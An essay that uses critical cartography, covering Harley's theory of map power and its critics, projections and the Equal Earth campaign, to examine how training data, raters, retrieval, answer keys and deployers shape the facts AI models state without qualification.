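# Critical cartography and the facts AI models treat as settled

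## What maps and AI models decide for their readers

Critical cartography is the study of maps as products and instruments of social power as well as records of terrain. Its scholars ask who paid for a map, who drew it, and which places and names the maker included or left out. Since the late 1980s, they have explained in some detail how a map made by particular people for particular purposes comes to look like plain description.

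Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, raise a similar question. Millions of people ask them for the name of a river, the capital of a country or the cause of a war, and often get back one sentence with no qualification, source or competing view. In this report, a settled fact is a statement presented in that form, whether or not it is true. Developers, raters, search engineers and others shape these statements through their choices about training data, later training, sources and instructions. Curated AI knowledge is what a model states about the world as a result of those choices.

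### What a mapmaker has to decide

A map can't show a country in full detail, so mapmakers remove most of the detail. Cartographers call this generalization, and Raposo (2017), in *Scale and Generalization*, defines its usual operations. Selection keeps some features and drops others. Simplification takes bends out of a line such as a coast or a border. Classification groups similar measurements, so a town of 12,000 people and a town of 45,000 may get the same dot. Exaggeration enlarges a symbol until the reader can see it. On a map at one to a million, a ten-metre road drawn at true width would be a hundredth of a millimetre across. The cartographer may then have to move a building sideways to keep it clear of the widened road. Raposo also shows that mapping software calculates a different area for Tennessee after its outline is simplified.

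In *How to Lie with Maps*, the geographer Monmonier describes a map's necessary distortions as white lies. He warns that any map is only "one of an indefinitely large number of maps" that someone could make from the same data. He worries that because readers sensibly accept that a map must leave things out, they are easy to mislead when a mapmaker leaves something out for a worse reason.

Mapmakers also decide which place names to use, and they seldom decide alone. They draw on a gazetteer, a dictionary of places in which each entry has at least a name, a location and a type such as river or town. *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) traces gazetteers from rulers' surveys such as the Domesday Book of 1086 to the databases behind web maps. For a long time national mapping authorities compiled most gazetteers, each for its own country. In the United States, the Board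 on Geographic Names makes the final decision on names. Geographers proposed a gazetteer of the whole world in 1891, and a United Nations council began to assemble one in the 1950s, but the governments could not settle their differences and it was never finished. There is still no master gazetteer, and existing gazetteers do not share a common standard.

According to that review, the developers of the Alexandria Digital Library gazetteer, a short-lived project that merged two American government databases, wrote a standard with fields for alternative names, dates, sources and the certainty of each item. They lacked the data to fill many of those fields. A program that reads such a record gets only a name and a pair of coordinates, without the information about certainty that the standard was designed to hold.

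### The field and its claim

*An Introduction to Critical Cartography* (Crampton and Krygier, 2006) defines critical cartography as a "one-two punch" of theoretical critique and new mapping practices. Critique here means examining the assumptions in a field of knowledge, including how its categories came about and what else was possible. The new practices are those of artists, community groups and programmers who make maps outside state agencies and the big commercial map houses. Crampton and Krygier argue that people who learned to distrust maps went on to make more of them. If an official map is a set of claims backed by power, other people can make maps with competing claims, which is the idea behind counter-mapping.

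*Critical Cartography* (Wood and Krygier, 2009) recounts the usual history of the field, which starts in 1986, when Denis Wood and John Fels analysed the official highway map of North Carolina to show what it promoted. The historian Brian Harley and David Woodward published the first volume of a new history of cartography in 1987, and between 1988 and 1991 Harley wrote the field's best-known essays, arguing that maps carry power. Wood's exhibition and best-selling book *The Power of Maps* followed in 1992, and in 1995 John Pickles's *Ground Truth* extended the argument to computer mapping. These critics all objected to the academic cartography of the post-war decades, which treated mapmaking as a science of clear design and tested its symbols on undergraduates. Wood and Krygier think this history has merit but is too narrow. Mapmakers had criticised one another through rival maps for centuries,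 and in a 1976 land-use study, a decade before the North Carolina paper, Inuit hunters, trappers and berry pickers in Canada marked all the land they had ever used.

Writers in critical cartography state its central claim differently. Thatcher (2018), in *Cartography and Power*, starts from the premise that maps can never be neutral. Crampton and Krygier are more careful about truth. They write that critique holds that power has a lot to do with the conditions under which people establish knowledge as true, not that the knowledge is false. The two positions are compatible, but the second is easier to apply to a language model. Even when a model names a capital city correctly, it makes sense to ask why it gave that answer and why it didn't hedge.

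### How a capital city gets into a model

For decades, the answer to "What is the capital of Equatorial Guinea?" was Malabo, on the island of Bioko. In January 2026, President Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo moved the capital by decree to Ciudad de la Paz, a new city in the mainland forest. *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (AFP, 2026) reports that the government had been planning the move since 2008. The city is still under construction. In November 2026, the Government of Equatorial Guinea called it the country's new "administrative capital" in *S.E. Nguema Obiang Mangue supervisa el avance de las obras*. According to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* profile, ministries still operate from Malabo and from Bata, a port on the mainland.

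So a careful person could answer "Ciudad de la Paz" or "Ciudad de la Paz in law and Malabo for many practical purposes". A model's default answer is the one it gives when the user specifies no viewpoint, country or source. People shape that answer at five stages.

The developer first chooses the text a model learns from, an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The model learns by predicting each next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in that text. For each prediction, training imposes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the collection held 1,000 sentences beginning "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is", of which 950 continued with Malabo and 50 with Ciudad de la Paz. If *p* is now the probability of Malabo, and the two cities are the only options, the average penalty is −0.95 log *p* − 0.05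 log(1 − *p*). This is smallest at *p* = 0.95, so the ideal model reproduces the split in its sources. But if the software always picks the most likely word, it prints Malabo every time, and the user never sees that one source sentence in twenty gave a different answer. Real models also pick up on dates and context, but a large body of older text still makes the older answer more likely by default.

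The developer may not have thought about Equatorial Guinea at all when choosing the training data. If it stopped collecting before January 2026, the decree is missing. If it collected little text in Spanish, it will have few of the government's own announcements. The developer also wrote filters to score pages for quality and remove duplicates. If fifty newspapers ran the same agency story about the new capital, a duplicate filter may keep one copy, but still keep thousands of older pages about Malabo because they are worded differently.

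After this first pass, a model continues text well but answers questions unreliably. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant by shaping how it answers and what it declines to say. In one common method, human raters compare two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The raters follow written guidelines, and developers also have other models rate answers using such guidelines. For example, a rater choosing between "Malabo" and two sentences that mention the decree would favour the one-word answer if the guidelines value brevity, but the longer one if they call for recent changes to be mentioned. Such ratings teach a model few new facts about Africa. They have more influence on how it presents what it has learned, including whether it adds a caveat when the evidence is mixed.

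Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a question is asked and answer from them. A search program ranks pages, often cuts them into passages, and gives the top few to the model. The order of results can then matter more than anything in training. The World Bank's profile places "the capital, Malabo" on Bioko in one sentence and in the next reports that a decree made Ciudad de la Paz the official capital. A program that cuts the text between those sentences could give the model only one of them. AFP's story would lead a model to name the new city, and the government's phrase "administrative capital" might lead it to answer that the country has two capitals. Retrieval is the quickest way to bring a model up to date, but it also gives a good deal of authority to whoever designs the ranking.

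Test sets influence models earlier, during development, and few users have heard of them. A test set is a list of questions with an answer key that somebody wrote on a particular day. If the key lists Malabo as the capital, a model whose answer reflects the decree loses a mark. These marks matter because developers use scores to compare versions of a model and keep the better one. They also train models on questions with checkable answers, rewarding them for matching the key, so whoever wrote the key is in effect teaching the model. If the key allows only one city and the scoring program requires an exact match, an answer that explains the change may earn nothing.

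The deployer, the company or public body that builds a product on the model, comes last. It can add its own instructions before every question, usually where the user can't see them. A quiz app's instructions might limit answers to one or two words. An embassy might require the place names that its foreign ministry uses, and a newspaper might supply today's date and require a source. The same model could then give three different answers to the same question, and each reader would assume that the answer they got is what "the AI" knows.

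An atlas, like an AI model, is the work of several parties, from the surveyor to the names board to the editor, but it normally prints a publisher and a year. A chatbot that retrieves pages may list them, but its answer will not show the filter, the rating guideline, the answer key or the deployer's instruction. Finding a choice behind a statement is only a first step towards showing that the choice favoured someone. An outdated answer about Malabo, for example, may serve nobody's interest.

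### Three kinds of statement

The standard for a good answer depends on the kind of statement. A measured fact is one that people can check by observation, such as the height printed beside a summit on a map. Another example is a model's answer that Malabo and Ciudad de la Paz are about 330 kilometres apart in a straight line, which anyone can calculate from their coordinates. Measurement still involves some choice, as the Tennessee example shows, because a length or area depends on how finely someone traces the edge. But a mapmaker can state that choice, and two people who make it the same way will get the same number.

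A fact by decision is true because an authority or an agreement made it so. The star that marks a capital on a wall map records a fact of this kind, and so does the name beside it, since Malabo was called Santa Isabel until 1973. When a model names Ciudad de la Paz as the official capital, a copy of the decree could confirm the answer, but a survey of the site could not. People can be wrong about such facts, but the facts always depend on who decided them and when. If two governments decide differently, a model that gives a single unhedged answer takes a side. Even with one government and one decree, the word "capital" can be ambiguous, because it usually covers both the legal capital, which is a matter of decision, and the city where the ministries work, which a visitor can observe. In Equatorial Guinea in 2026, these are no longer the same city.

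Choices of emphasis are harder to identify because every part of the result may be accurate. Ciudad de la Paz, the capital of Equatorial Guinea, had roughly 2,000 people in 2022. A map of Africa that selected towns by population would leave it out, while one that selected them by political status would mark it with a star and might show Malabo, with nearly 300,000 people, as an ordinary dot. A model faces a similar choice when asked to describe the country in a sentence. The World Bank classes Equatorial Guinea as an upper-middle-income country and also puts poverty there at 61% in 2025. An answer based on the classification would be as accurate as one based on the poverty rate, but it would leave a very different impression.

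Much confused argument about maps, and now about models, comes from mixing up measurements, decisions made by an authority, and choices of emphasis. A critic who calls a mountain's height political because a state paid for the survey has explained why someone measured it, but has given no reason to doubt the figure. An engineer who scores answers to "What is the capital?" as if they were measurements is relying on an authority's decision without saying so. Checking each sentence can't settle a complaint about emphasis, because the complaint is about what came first and what was left out.

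### When a lesson about maps applies to models

Maps and models differ enough that a resemblance between them proves little. Everyone who buys a printed map gets the same sheet, and a critic can point to the line they object to. A model generates each answer anew, and the answer may change with the wording of the question, the language or the user's settings. Before applying a lesson from cartography to models, we therefore need to check whether the same cause operates in them, whether anyone has measured its effect there, and whether there is a point at which someone can apply the remedy.

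Mapmakers have long been advised to date every map, because the world keeps changing after they stop collecting information. It also keeps changing after a developer stops collecting training text. Models have the further problem that older text continues to outweigh newer text even after the newer text has arrived. An audit, which is a systematic set of test questions put to a model from outside, can measure the effect. An auditor could ask a range of models for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, in English and in Spanish, with retrieval on and off, and count how often they named each city.

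The remedy carries over less well to AI models. A developer can publish the date on which it stopped collecting text, and a deployer can require a date in the answer. But a map reader can tell roughly how old the information is from the survey date, whereas a model's cut-off date gives only the latest date the information could be from. The sentence about Malabo may be based on pages from 1995. Other lessons fail different parts of the test. If the cause matches but nobody has measured the effect, the lesson is still a hypothesis. If an auditor has measured the effect but only the developer has access to the stage that produces it, people who object to an answer know what is wrong but can't act on it.

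## Harley's case that maps carry power, and the objections

Brian Harley taught geography at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee until his death in December 1991. He began as an empiricist, working on methods for evaluating old maps, and Edney, in *Harley's Cartographic Theories* (2005), dates his turn towards theories of power to 1982. Harley's fullest statement of the argument that maps carry power, *Deconstructing the Map* (1989), opens with a complaint that his fellow historians had accepted cartographers' own account of their work. He wanted historians to begin from the premise that "cartography is seldom what cartographers say it is".

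### Two sets of rules

Harley took his first method from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who studied knowledge by asking which rules allow people in a given period to make certain statements and count some of them as true. Foucault called a body of statements that follows such rules a discourse. Harley asked what rules European mapmakers had followed since the seventeenth century and found two sets, one technical and one cultural.

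The technical rules, set out in the manuals, assume that the things on a map exist independently of the mapmaker, that mathematics can express them, that only systematic observation and measurement lead to the truth about them, and that other people can verify the result. Harley accepts that mapmakers who worked this way got better instruments and finer classifications, but he objects to the attitudes that accompanied the work. Cartographers believed in steady progress towards the correct map, so they looked down on older maps and on those of other cultures. They also policed what counted as cartography. Harley uses the word "vigilantism" for the "Media Map Watch" that began in Britain in 1984, in which several hundred members of cartographic and geographical societies sent in several thousand maps and diagrams for checking.

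The cultural rules come from the society around the mapmaker and concern matters such as religion, politics, ethnicity and class. Mapmaking manuals leave them out, though Harley thinks they may matter as much as surveying. One is the rule of ethnocentricity, by which many societies have put their own territory at the centre of the world map. He finds it in the cosmic diagrams of pre-Columbian North America and in maps from Babylonia, Greece, China, the medieval Islamic world and Christian Europe, though he notes exceptions. The Renaissance gave European mapmakers coordinates and accurate scale, but in Harley's view it also confirmed their belief that Europe was the centre.

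The other cultural rule concerns rank. Harley's example, which follows a reading by the French critic Louis Marin, is a map of Paris that Jacques Gomboust, the king's engineer, surveyed in 1652. Gomboust drew the churches and important mansions as small pictures that resemble the buildings, and marked every ordinary house with the same dot. Each building's position follows geometry, but how closely its symbol resembles it depends on its place in the social and religious order. Harley turns this into a general rule, "the more powerful, the more prominent", and lists the ways mapmakers apply it: the size of a symbol, the thickness of a line, the height of lettering, hatching and colour. He doesn't think mapmakers did this consciously. Someone who has always taken it for granted that a castle matters more than a peasant's house will draw the castle larger without meaning to flatter its owner.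 He also thinks the survey and the ranking support each other. A reader who finds the streets in the right places has some reason to trust the whole sheet, and absorbs the ranking along with the streets.

The example is weaker evidence than Harley suggests. Churches are tall, most people know them by name, and strangers find their way by them, so a mapmaker with no respect for rank might have drawn them too. To tell whether Gomboust chose buildings for their rank or their usefulness as landmarks, we would need to compare buildings that have only one of the two, such as a small mansion behind a high wall and a large market hall in plain view. If he drew the mansion and reduced the hall to dots, rank would be the better explanation. Harley doesn't make that comparison. However, Gomboust did treat mansions and townhouses differently even though they are equally private, which favours Harley's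 explanation.

Harley took his method of deconstruction from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. It involves looking for places in a text, often a casual metaphor or a footnote, where the rhetoric works against what the writer meant to state. His model for applying it to maps is Wood and Fels's study of the North Carolina highway map. They began with the back of the sheet, where the state had printed a welcome from the governor, a ferry schedule and a motorist's prayer. A cartographer would reply that this is only a road map, which nobody expects to be scientific. Harley agrees that the prayer won't stop a driver from getting from A to B, but he refuses to exempt plain scientific maps. He argues that their accuracy and austere design convey authority, as a coat of arms did on older maps.

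Harley admits that Foucault and Derrida are in some respects incompatible. In a note he rejects the view, often attributed to Derrida, that nothing lies outside the text. He sides with Foucault because he wants to know what maps do in society.

### External and internal power

External power is the more familiar kind. Patrons, ministers and churches exert it on mapmakers when they commission or censor a map, and states exert it with maps when they collect taxes or fight wars. It appears in particular acts of policy, so a historian can look for the order or the censor's letter. Internal power is built into mapmaking itself, through the categories a compiler selects, the way details are generalised and ranked, and the style of the drawing. Harley adapted the idea from the philosopher Joseph Rouse, who had written about power inside science. He compares the map workshop, which standardises people's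 picture of the world, to a factory that standardises its goods. He says nobody exercises this power deliberately or from a centre.

In practice one kind of power can turn into the other. Monmonier's (2001) review of *The New Nature of Maps*, a posthumous collection of Harley's essays, mentions Harley's example of the green woodland tint on United States Geological Survey maps. A military interest in tree cover determines where the green goes. This is external power, because an institution wanted something from the mapmakers. Once the tint is in the specification, however, a draughtsman can apply it for a whole career without thinking about troops. A walker who buys the map gets the army's category along with the contours, although the trees it marks are real and the walker can check them.

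### What the terrain can settle

Many working cartographers would answer Harley that a map can be wrong. Keith Clarke, a geographer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, defends a version of this view in a forum, introduced by Seemann (2020), on one of Edney's books. Clarke defines a map as a symbolic representation of geographical features in their reference frame and context. A reference frame is a system of coordinates that gives every point on the ground a position. For Clarke, it is what makes a map useful. Anyone with an instrument can go to a point and check its position against the map. Surveyors can estimate the errors in their measurements, and later surveyors with better instruments can reduce them. Clarke divides the history of positioning into three eras, separated by the invention of the chronometer and, about 200 years later, of the Global Positioning System.

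In his classes he uses a 1969 government map of part of Utah, Rozel Point SW, which is printed entirely in one flat tint of blue. Its only feature is the Great Salt Lake, with an elevation of 4,193 feet, measured in 1966. The government printed the sheet to complete a series, so that users could join it to its neighbours. A hostile power's surveyor who measured the lake's level on the same day would have got the same figure, within instrument error, though a critic could fairly ask why a state would print a map of nothing but water.

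How people find errors in maps strengthens the defence. In 1988 a Soviet official admitted that his country had faked its maps for fifty years. Western mapmakers then congratulated themselves, which Harley treats as Cold War rhetoric, and some of it surely was. But nobody can fake a map unless towns and rivers have positions that a map can get wrong. Harley relies on this himself when he writes that states have censored and falsified maps. Media Map Watch members may have been pompous about newspaper graphics, but they found numerous errors that an editor could have corrected.

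Omissions, however many, also don't make a map's remaining statements false. Jeremy Black, in *Maps and Politics*, observes that most maps show the land in unclouded daylight, although a night view, with settlements marked by their lights, would be just as realistic. Someone who owns only the daylight map lacks some information about where people live and how much electricity they use, but has learned nothing false about the rivers.

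The accuracy view doesn't depend on European conventions either. Barbara Belyea, a literary scholar at the University of Calgary, tells a story in Seemann's forum about J. B. Tyrrell, whom the Geological Survey of Canada sent in 1892 to find a new route to Lake Athabasca. Ithingo, one of his Chipewyan canoemen, mentioned that a river they were passing led to caribou grounds on the tundra. Tyrrell asked him to sketch the route, and he did so on two sheets of the Survey's letterhead. He put the starting point at the bottom, close to his body, and drew a chain of rivers and lakes up the page. Tyrrell only had to find his place in the chain, and the sketch became his only guide on the first of two famous Arctic explorations. Belyea tells the story to show how narrow the standard idea of a map is, which supports Harley's complaint about the technical rules. It also supports his opponents, because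 Tyrrell could check the sketch by paddling on to see whether the next lake was there.

Harley had already conceded much of this. In a 1988 essay that Henderson and Waterstone reprint in *Geographic Thought* (2009), he wrote that maps are in themselves neither true nor false "except in the narrowest Euclidean sense". That exception covers every position, distance and height on a map, which is much of what people buy maps for. In the 1989 essay he went further and described cartographic facts as "only facts within a specific cultural perspective". For measured facts this is wrong, or at least badly put, since culture and money influence what people measure, and in what units, but not whether the figure is right.

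The same sentence is nearly right for facts by decision. Harley's 1988 essay mentions Pope Alexander VI dividing the New World between Spain and Portugal, and the British partition of India in 1947. No surveyor could have found those lines on the ground beforehand. Somebody drew them and others enforced them, and Harley notes that such maps often acquired the force of law. A map like this helps create the fact it shows, and calling it accurate means only that it matches the decision.

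Harley's claims about emphasis fall somewhere in between. "The more powerful, the more prominent" is a good hypothesis for reading a map, but it needs testing each time by asking what a mapmaker with the same survey and different loyalties would have drawn larger. His sweeping conclusion that a map is "never neutral" is true of emphasis in a rather weak sense, since any map has to make some things more prominent than others.

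### What other map historians objected to

*Cartographica* published the essay and, in its next issue, a set of responses that runs to 33 pages, according to Edney's *Classified Bibliography*. One of the more searching later critics was J. H. Andrews, a friend and frequent correspondent of Harley's, who wrote the introduction to the posthumous collection. Andrews observes that Harley thinks mapmakers are less objective than they suppose, and asks whether the same is true of Harley. In Monmonier's account of Andrews's argument, Harley makes too much of minor decoration and reads unfriendly intent into size, colour and position. A mapmaker may put the reader's own country in the middle just to make the map easy to use, or leave a blank because there was nothing to put there.

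Andrews's most damaging objection is that so much of the weight of Harley's explanations "is borne by his contexts" and so little, sometimes none, by the maps. The Gomboust map illustrates that seventeenth-century France had a king and a powerful Church, but if we already know that, it isn't clear what we have learned from the map. Andrews accepts a weak version of the thesis, that people make maps against a background of capitalism, nationalism and religious prejudice, but he adds that Harley's predecessors already knew this.

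Monmonier, who liked Harley and shared his dislike of scientific posturing, questions his claims about the effects of maps. Harley had argued that world maps which centred on Europe and enlarged the high latitudes must have contributed to a European sense of superiority. Monmonier replies that neither Harley nor anyone else has offered convincing evidence that enlarged shapes had even a minor influence on war, conquest or diplomacy. Harley partly recognised this, since a note in his 1989 essay says that the link between maps and people's mental picture of the world had still to be "thoroughly explored". He uses the word "power" both for what mapmakers chose to draw, of which he has many examples, and for what readers came to believe as a result, for which he has very little evidence.

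Harley's criticism of other scholars also needs checking. He faulted the map historian Leo Bagrow for a preface that seemed to exclude scientific maps from the subject altogether. Edney (2020), in *Harley's Understandable, but Misplaced, Criticism of Bagrow's "History of Cartography"*, says that he used to repeat the charge himself. Then he read the 1951 German original and found that Bagrow's position was less absolute than the English translation had led him and Harley to think.

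Belyea objects to the way map historians use theory. She writes in Seemann's forum that a discourse, in Foucault's sense, is an organising design that runs through institutions, events and even personal relationships, and that it regulates people rather than being regulated by them. Her immediate target is Edney, who had described a discourse as a network of people, but she extends the charge to other map scholars who borrow terms without the theories behind them. Harley is open to the same charge, because his essay cites Derrida's ideas mostly through commentators such as Christopher Norris. It also moves between describing a power that nobody deliberately exercises and making claims like "Cartographers manufacture power". Denis Wood thinks the trouble went deeper, and that Harley never freed himself from representationalism, the assumption that a map is first of all a picture of a territory.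 Complaints about distortion usually rely on that assumption, because they imply that a map could be undistorted.

Edney replies to Belyea by asking how a discourse could ever change if it only regulated people. He compares discourse to a language. Speakers must follow the rules to be understood, but the rules leave room for variation, and enough variation makes new rules. He is also impatient with the debate over whether maps are factual or social. He recalls someone, probably Harley, conceding after a long argument about politics that sometimes you just need a map to tell you how to get home. Edney calls this a cop-out because it accepts both claims without explaining either.

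His alternative is to study particular groups of people who make, share and use maps for a common purpose. Edney (2022), in *Making Explicit the Implicit, Idealized Understanding of "Map" and "Cartography"*, gives the example of Portland, Maine, before the Civil War. Residents who mapped the city for other residents laid its peninsula across the page to save space, included the far shore of the river to show the extent of the port, and listed the churches and institutions in a key placed in the water. People from elsewhere mapped the same streets to the national standards of civil engineers, so they put north at the top and labelled the buildings on the map itself. This is a better answer to Andrews than Harley ever gave, because Edney supports his argument by comparing two sets of maps, whereas Harley relied on the historical background.

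### How much a reader can remake

Kitchin and Dodge (2007), in *Rethinking maps*, shift attention from the maker to the user. They argue that maps are never fully formed and that there is only mapping, which people do to solve problems such as how to get between two places or how to understand a pattern. A sheet of paper becomes a map again each time someone uses it for a purpose. They hoped this view would give a common framework to technical researchers, who ask how to make maps work, and to critics, who ask whom maps serve.

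The idea helps with a problem Harley leaves open. A landlord can use an estate survey to raise rents, and a tenant can bring the same survey to court to prove where a hedge runs. If the power were all in the drawing, it would be hard to explain how both can use it. But what a user can do has limits. Edney mentions performance artists who try to navigate one city with a map of another. Whatever meaning they give the map, the streets will not be where it shows them. Readers can change what a map is for, and to some extent what it means to them, but not how accurate its measurements are.

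Kitchin and Dodge's account fits AI models fairly well, since a model generates each answer anew. But a critic of a model can't study a single fixed object, as Marin did with Gomboust's map.

### Models and training sets as actors

Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Posthuman Cartography?*, extend the critique of maps to AI. "Posthuman" here refers to theories that question the sharp line between humans and everything else. They mainly study maps that people make with AI, for instance by typing a request into an image generator, but most of their analysis would also apply to a model that answers questions about places in words. They use actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, which treats non-human things as actors on a level with people and studies how they all affect one another.

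Their list of actors includes training sets, models, data annotators, AI researchers, members of the public, companies and governments, and they trace the connections between them. A developer who trains a model on existing maps also trains it on the choices of earlier mapmakers. Annotators, many of whom do piecework through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, may have to label disputed land in a region whose history they don't know. Researchers choose the function that training will optimise. Companies reuse the same few large models across many products, so one fault can appear in all of those products.

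This is a useful inventory of internal power because it includes a modern counterpart for most of the steps Harley listed, including compiling, selecting and classifying. But Lin and Zhao acknowledge that little empirical research existed when they wrote, and say they wanted to start a conversation. Some of the studies they cite found that ChatGPT gave worse answers about rural and Indigenous areas of the United States, and another found that the image generator DALL-E 2 produced maps biased towards particular geopolitical identities. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the findings are a poor guide to how large these faults are now, though they are a good reason to test current models for them.

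Treating everything in the network as an equal also creates a problem. Lin and Zhao's proposed remedy is reflexivity, the continuing practice of examining one's own biases, values and position. They write that all participants must do this, but they have just said that the network includes training sets and models. A training set can't examine its position, so the duty falls back on the people, who are far from equal. According to Lin and Zhao, American labour law usually treats Mechanical Turk workers as self-employed, so minimum wage rules generally don't protect them. However carefully such a worker thinks about a label, they still have to follow the guideline, while the person who wrote it can change it. Actor-network theory helps trace how an answer came about, but working out who ought to fix it requires the distinction between people and things that the theory plays down.

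### Whether internal power needs an author

Harley says that internal power doesn't need anyone to intend it and goes beyond the categories of intended and unintended. Still, in all his examples a person drew the map. Gomboust decided, house by house, to draw a dot, though he may never have decided that the Church outranked the baker.

Suppose a user asks an AI model to describe a cathedral town, and its training text contains ten sentences about the cathedral for every one about the housing estate across the river. The answer will very likely begin with the cathedral. This fits Harley's rule, "the more powerful, the more prominent", even though no one has drawn anything. Thousands of writers each had their reasons for mentioning the cathedral, and training combined what they wrote. Belyea's reading of Foucault, in which rules work through everyone without belonging to anyone, seems to describe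 this better than it describes Gomboust.

Edney's question about change is then the important one. In Portland, a resident who disliked the usual map could print another, and the next mapmaker might copy it. A chatbot's user can press a feedback button or publish an essay about the housing estate, but neither will change the model's usual answers until a developer decides to train on it. A chatbot that uses a search program might find the essay sooner. So a few people may still control changes to a pattern that nobody wrote.

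Without an author, a critic loses some evidence. Gomboust printed a letter on his map to justify his methods, and a historian can compare it with the drawing. Users can ask a model why it began with the cathedral, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe how the first answer was produced. Andrews's worry about reading too much into a blank on a map applies even more to models, because one answer that omits the housing estate could be an accident of sampling.

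An auditor can get round this by putting the same question to a model many times and counting the share of answers that mention a feature. With *n* answers, the margin of error on that share is at most about 1/√*n*, or five percentage points for 400 answers. If a cathedral appeared in 90% of those 400 answers and a market hall in 30%, the difference would be far larger than chance could explain. As with the map of Paris, the auditor would still have to rule out the innocent explanation, that the cathedral is larger or older, by choosing a hall that matches it in size and age. We would also need a separate study of readers to learn whether the order of the sentences changes what they think of the town, which is the kind of evidence Monmonier found missing in Harley.

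A critic also loses someone to complain to. When a resident objects to a model's description, the developer can truthfully reply that nobody chose those words. That is a good answer to an accusation of malice, but it is weaker after an audit, because the developer then knows about the pattern and has some means of changing it, such as adjusting the training data or the guidelines for raters. If the developer releases the next version with the pattern intact, it has chosen to do so, and people can reasonably ask why.

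## Map projections and a model's default answer

A developer who receives such a complaint may reply that a model has to begin its description somewhere, so some pattern is unavoidable. Mapmakers can make the same argument about flat maps of the world, since mathematicians have proved that every flat map distorts the globe in some way.

### Why a flat map has to distort

In 1827 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that a surface's curvature can be calculated from distances measured along it. By his measure, a sphere of radius *R* has curvature 1/*R*² at every point, while a sheet of paper has zero curvature, even when rolled into a tube. A map that reproduced every distance on the globe at a single scale would have to be curved by this measure too, so no flat map can do it.

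The equator is about 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole in every direction and about 40,000 kilometres long. On a flat map of any scale, a circle with a radius of 10,000 kilometres has a circumference of about 62,800 kilometres, so a mapmaker can show either the distance to the Pole or the length of the equator correctly, but not both.

Cartographers have to choose which errors to accept. A projection is a rule for moving positions from the globe to the page. Gerardus Mercator designed his in 1569 for sailors, who wanted a chart on which a straight line was a course they could steer by holding one compass bearing. His projection therefore had to preserve angles.

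On the globe, the circle at latitude φ is shorter than the equator by a factor of cos φ. Mercator drew all circles of latitude at the same length, which stretches the map from east to west by 1/cos φ. To keep the angles true, he had to stretch it from north to south by the same amount. Adding up the north-south stretches from the equator puts latitude φ at a height of *R* ln tan(45° + φ/2), where *R* is the globe's radius. This height is infinite at the Pole, so no Mercator map can show the Pole. Areas grow by the product of the two stretches, 1/cos² φ. At 60 degrees, roughly the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki, the cosine is one half, so the map doubles lengths and quadruples areas.

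Greenland extends from about 60 degrees north to nearly 84. Mercator's projection enlarges areas at the northern tip about 80 times, and the island as a whole roughly 14 times. Africa lies across the equator and is hardly enlarged. It is actually about 14 times the size of Greenland, so the two look about equal on Mercator's map.

No flat map of the globe can have true areas and true angles everywhere. True angles require the same stretch in all directions at each point, while true areas require any stretch east–west or north–south to be offset by an equal squeeze in the other direction, so that the two scale factors multiply to one. A map that met both conditions would have a scale factor of exactly one everywhere, which would make every distance correct, and Gauss showed that no flat map of a sphere can do that.

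In the late nineteenth century, Nicolas Auguste Tissot found a way to show how a projection distorts size and shape at any point. He imagined a tiny circle on the globe and worked out how it would appear on the map. On Mercator's map the circles stay round but get larger towards the poles, while on an equal-area map they keep the same area but most become ellipses.

### The Peters map

In 1973 the German historian Arno Peters presented a world map that showed areas in true proportion and accused cartographers of preserving a colonial picture of the world. He argued that Mercator's map made Europe and North America look far too big beside Africa, South America and India, and that people who grew up with it learned to think of the formerly colonised countries as small and unimportant. Churches and development agencies distributed his map widely, and Boston's public schools later adopted it.

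Peters's map made many cartographers furious. They pointed out that equal-area maps weren't new: Johann Heinrich Lambert had published one in 1772, and the Scottish clergyman James Gall had described Peters's own projection in 1855. They also objected to the shapes, which are correct only at 45 degrees north and south. At the equator, everything is twice as tall as it should be for its width, and at 60 degrees, twice as wide for its height. The Congo is therefore badly stretched, while the most accurate shapes in the northern hemisphere lie along a line through France and northern Italy, even though the map was meant to correct a European bias. In 1989 the American Cartographic Association published an appeal against all rectangular world maps, including Mercator's and Peters's.

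Peters was right about the areas and about Mercator's navigation chart being a poor choice for a classroom wall. The charge of colonial bias is harder to support against the projection itself, because how much it enlarges a place depends only on latitude. It enlarges Siberia and Greenland as well as the countries that had empires. It is more useful to ask why publishers kept printing the chart for readers who would never navigate with it. They may have liked a large Europe, but they may also have copied what other publishers sold or wanted a rectangle that filled the page. Harley would have called the habit internal power. To distinguish between these explanations, a historian would have to study how publishers chose projections, for instance whether they kept Mercator for world maps after switching projections elsewhere in the same atlas.

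### The campaign for Equal Earth

In 2018 Bojan Šavrič, Tom Patterson and Bernhard Jenny published Equal Earth, an equal-area projection with curved sides that avoids the most severe stretching in the Peters projection. Two advocacy organisations, Africa No Filter and Speak Up Africa, began a campaign in 2024 to replace Mercator (Yieke 2026, *‘Correct the map’*). The African Union backed the campaign in June 2025, its member states voted for it unanimously in February 2026, and Togo took it to the United Nations. On 4 September 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution by 164 votes to one, with six abstentions.

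The resolution is milder than many headlines about it. According to Global Issues' *UN tells the world* (2026), it is non-binding and does not ban Mercator. It encourages governments, schools and technology companies to use Equal Earth or other equal-area maps when relative size matters, and to teach the limits of any flat map. It also calls the correction an act of "cognitive justice and memorial reparation". The United States, the only country to vote against the resolution, cited that wording as evidence of a radical ideological project. Britain voted in favour, but its delegate rejected the idea that old projections are in themselves a historical injustice, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript. India supported equal-area maps in general but declined to endorse Equal Earth or any other single projection.

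Ukraine, by contrast, abstained because it objected to how maps on the Equal Earth website showed territory that Russia occupies. A projection sets where each point appears on the page and does not determine who owns the territory. The European Union stated for the record that its vote did not endorse the website's maps. But people who adopt a projection often download a finished map with it, and so accept the mapmaker's other choices without considering them.

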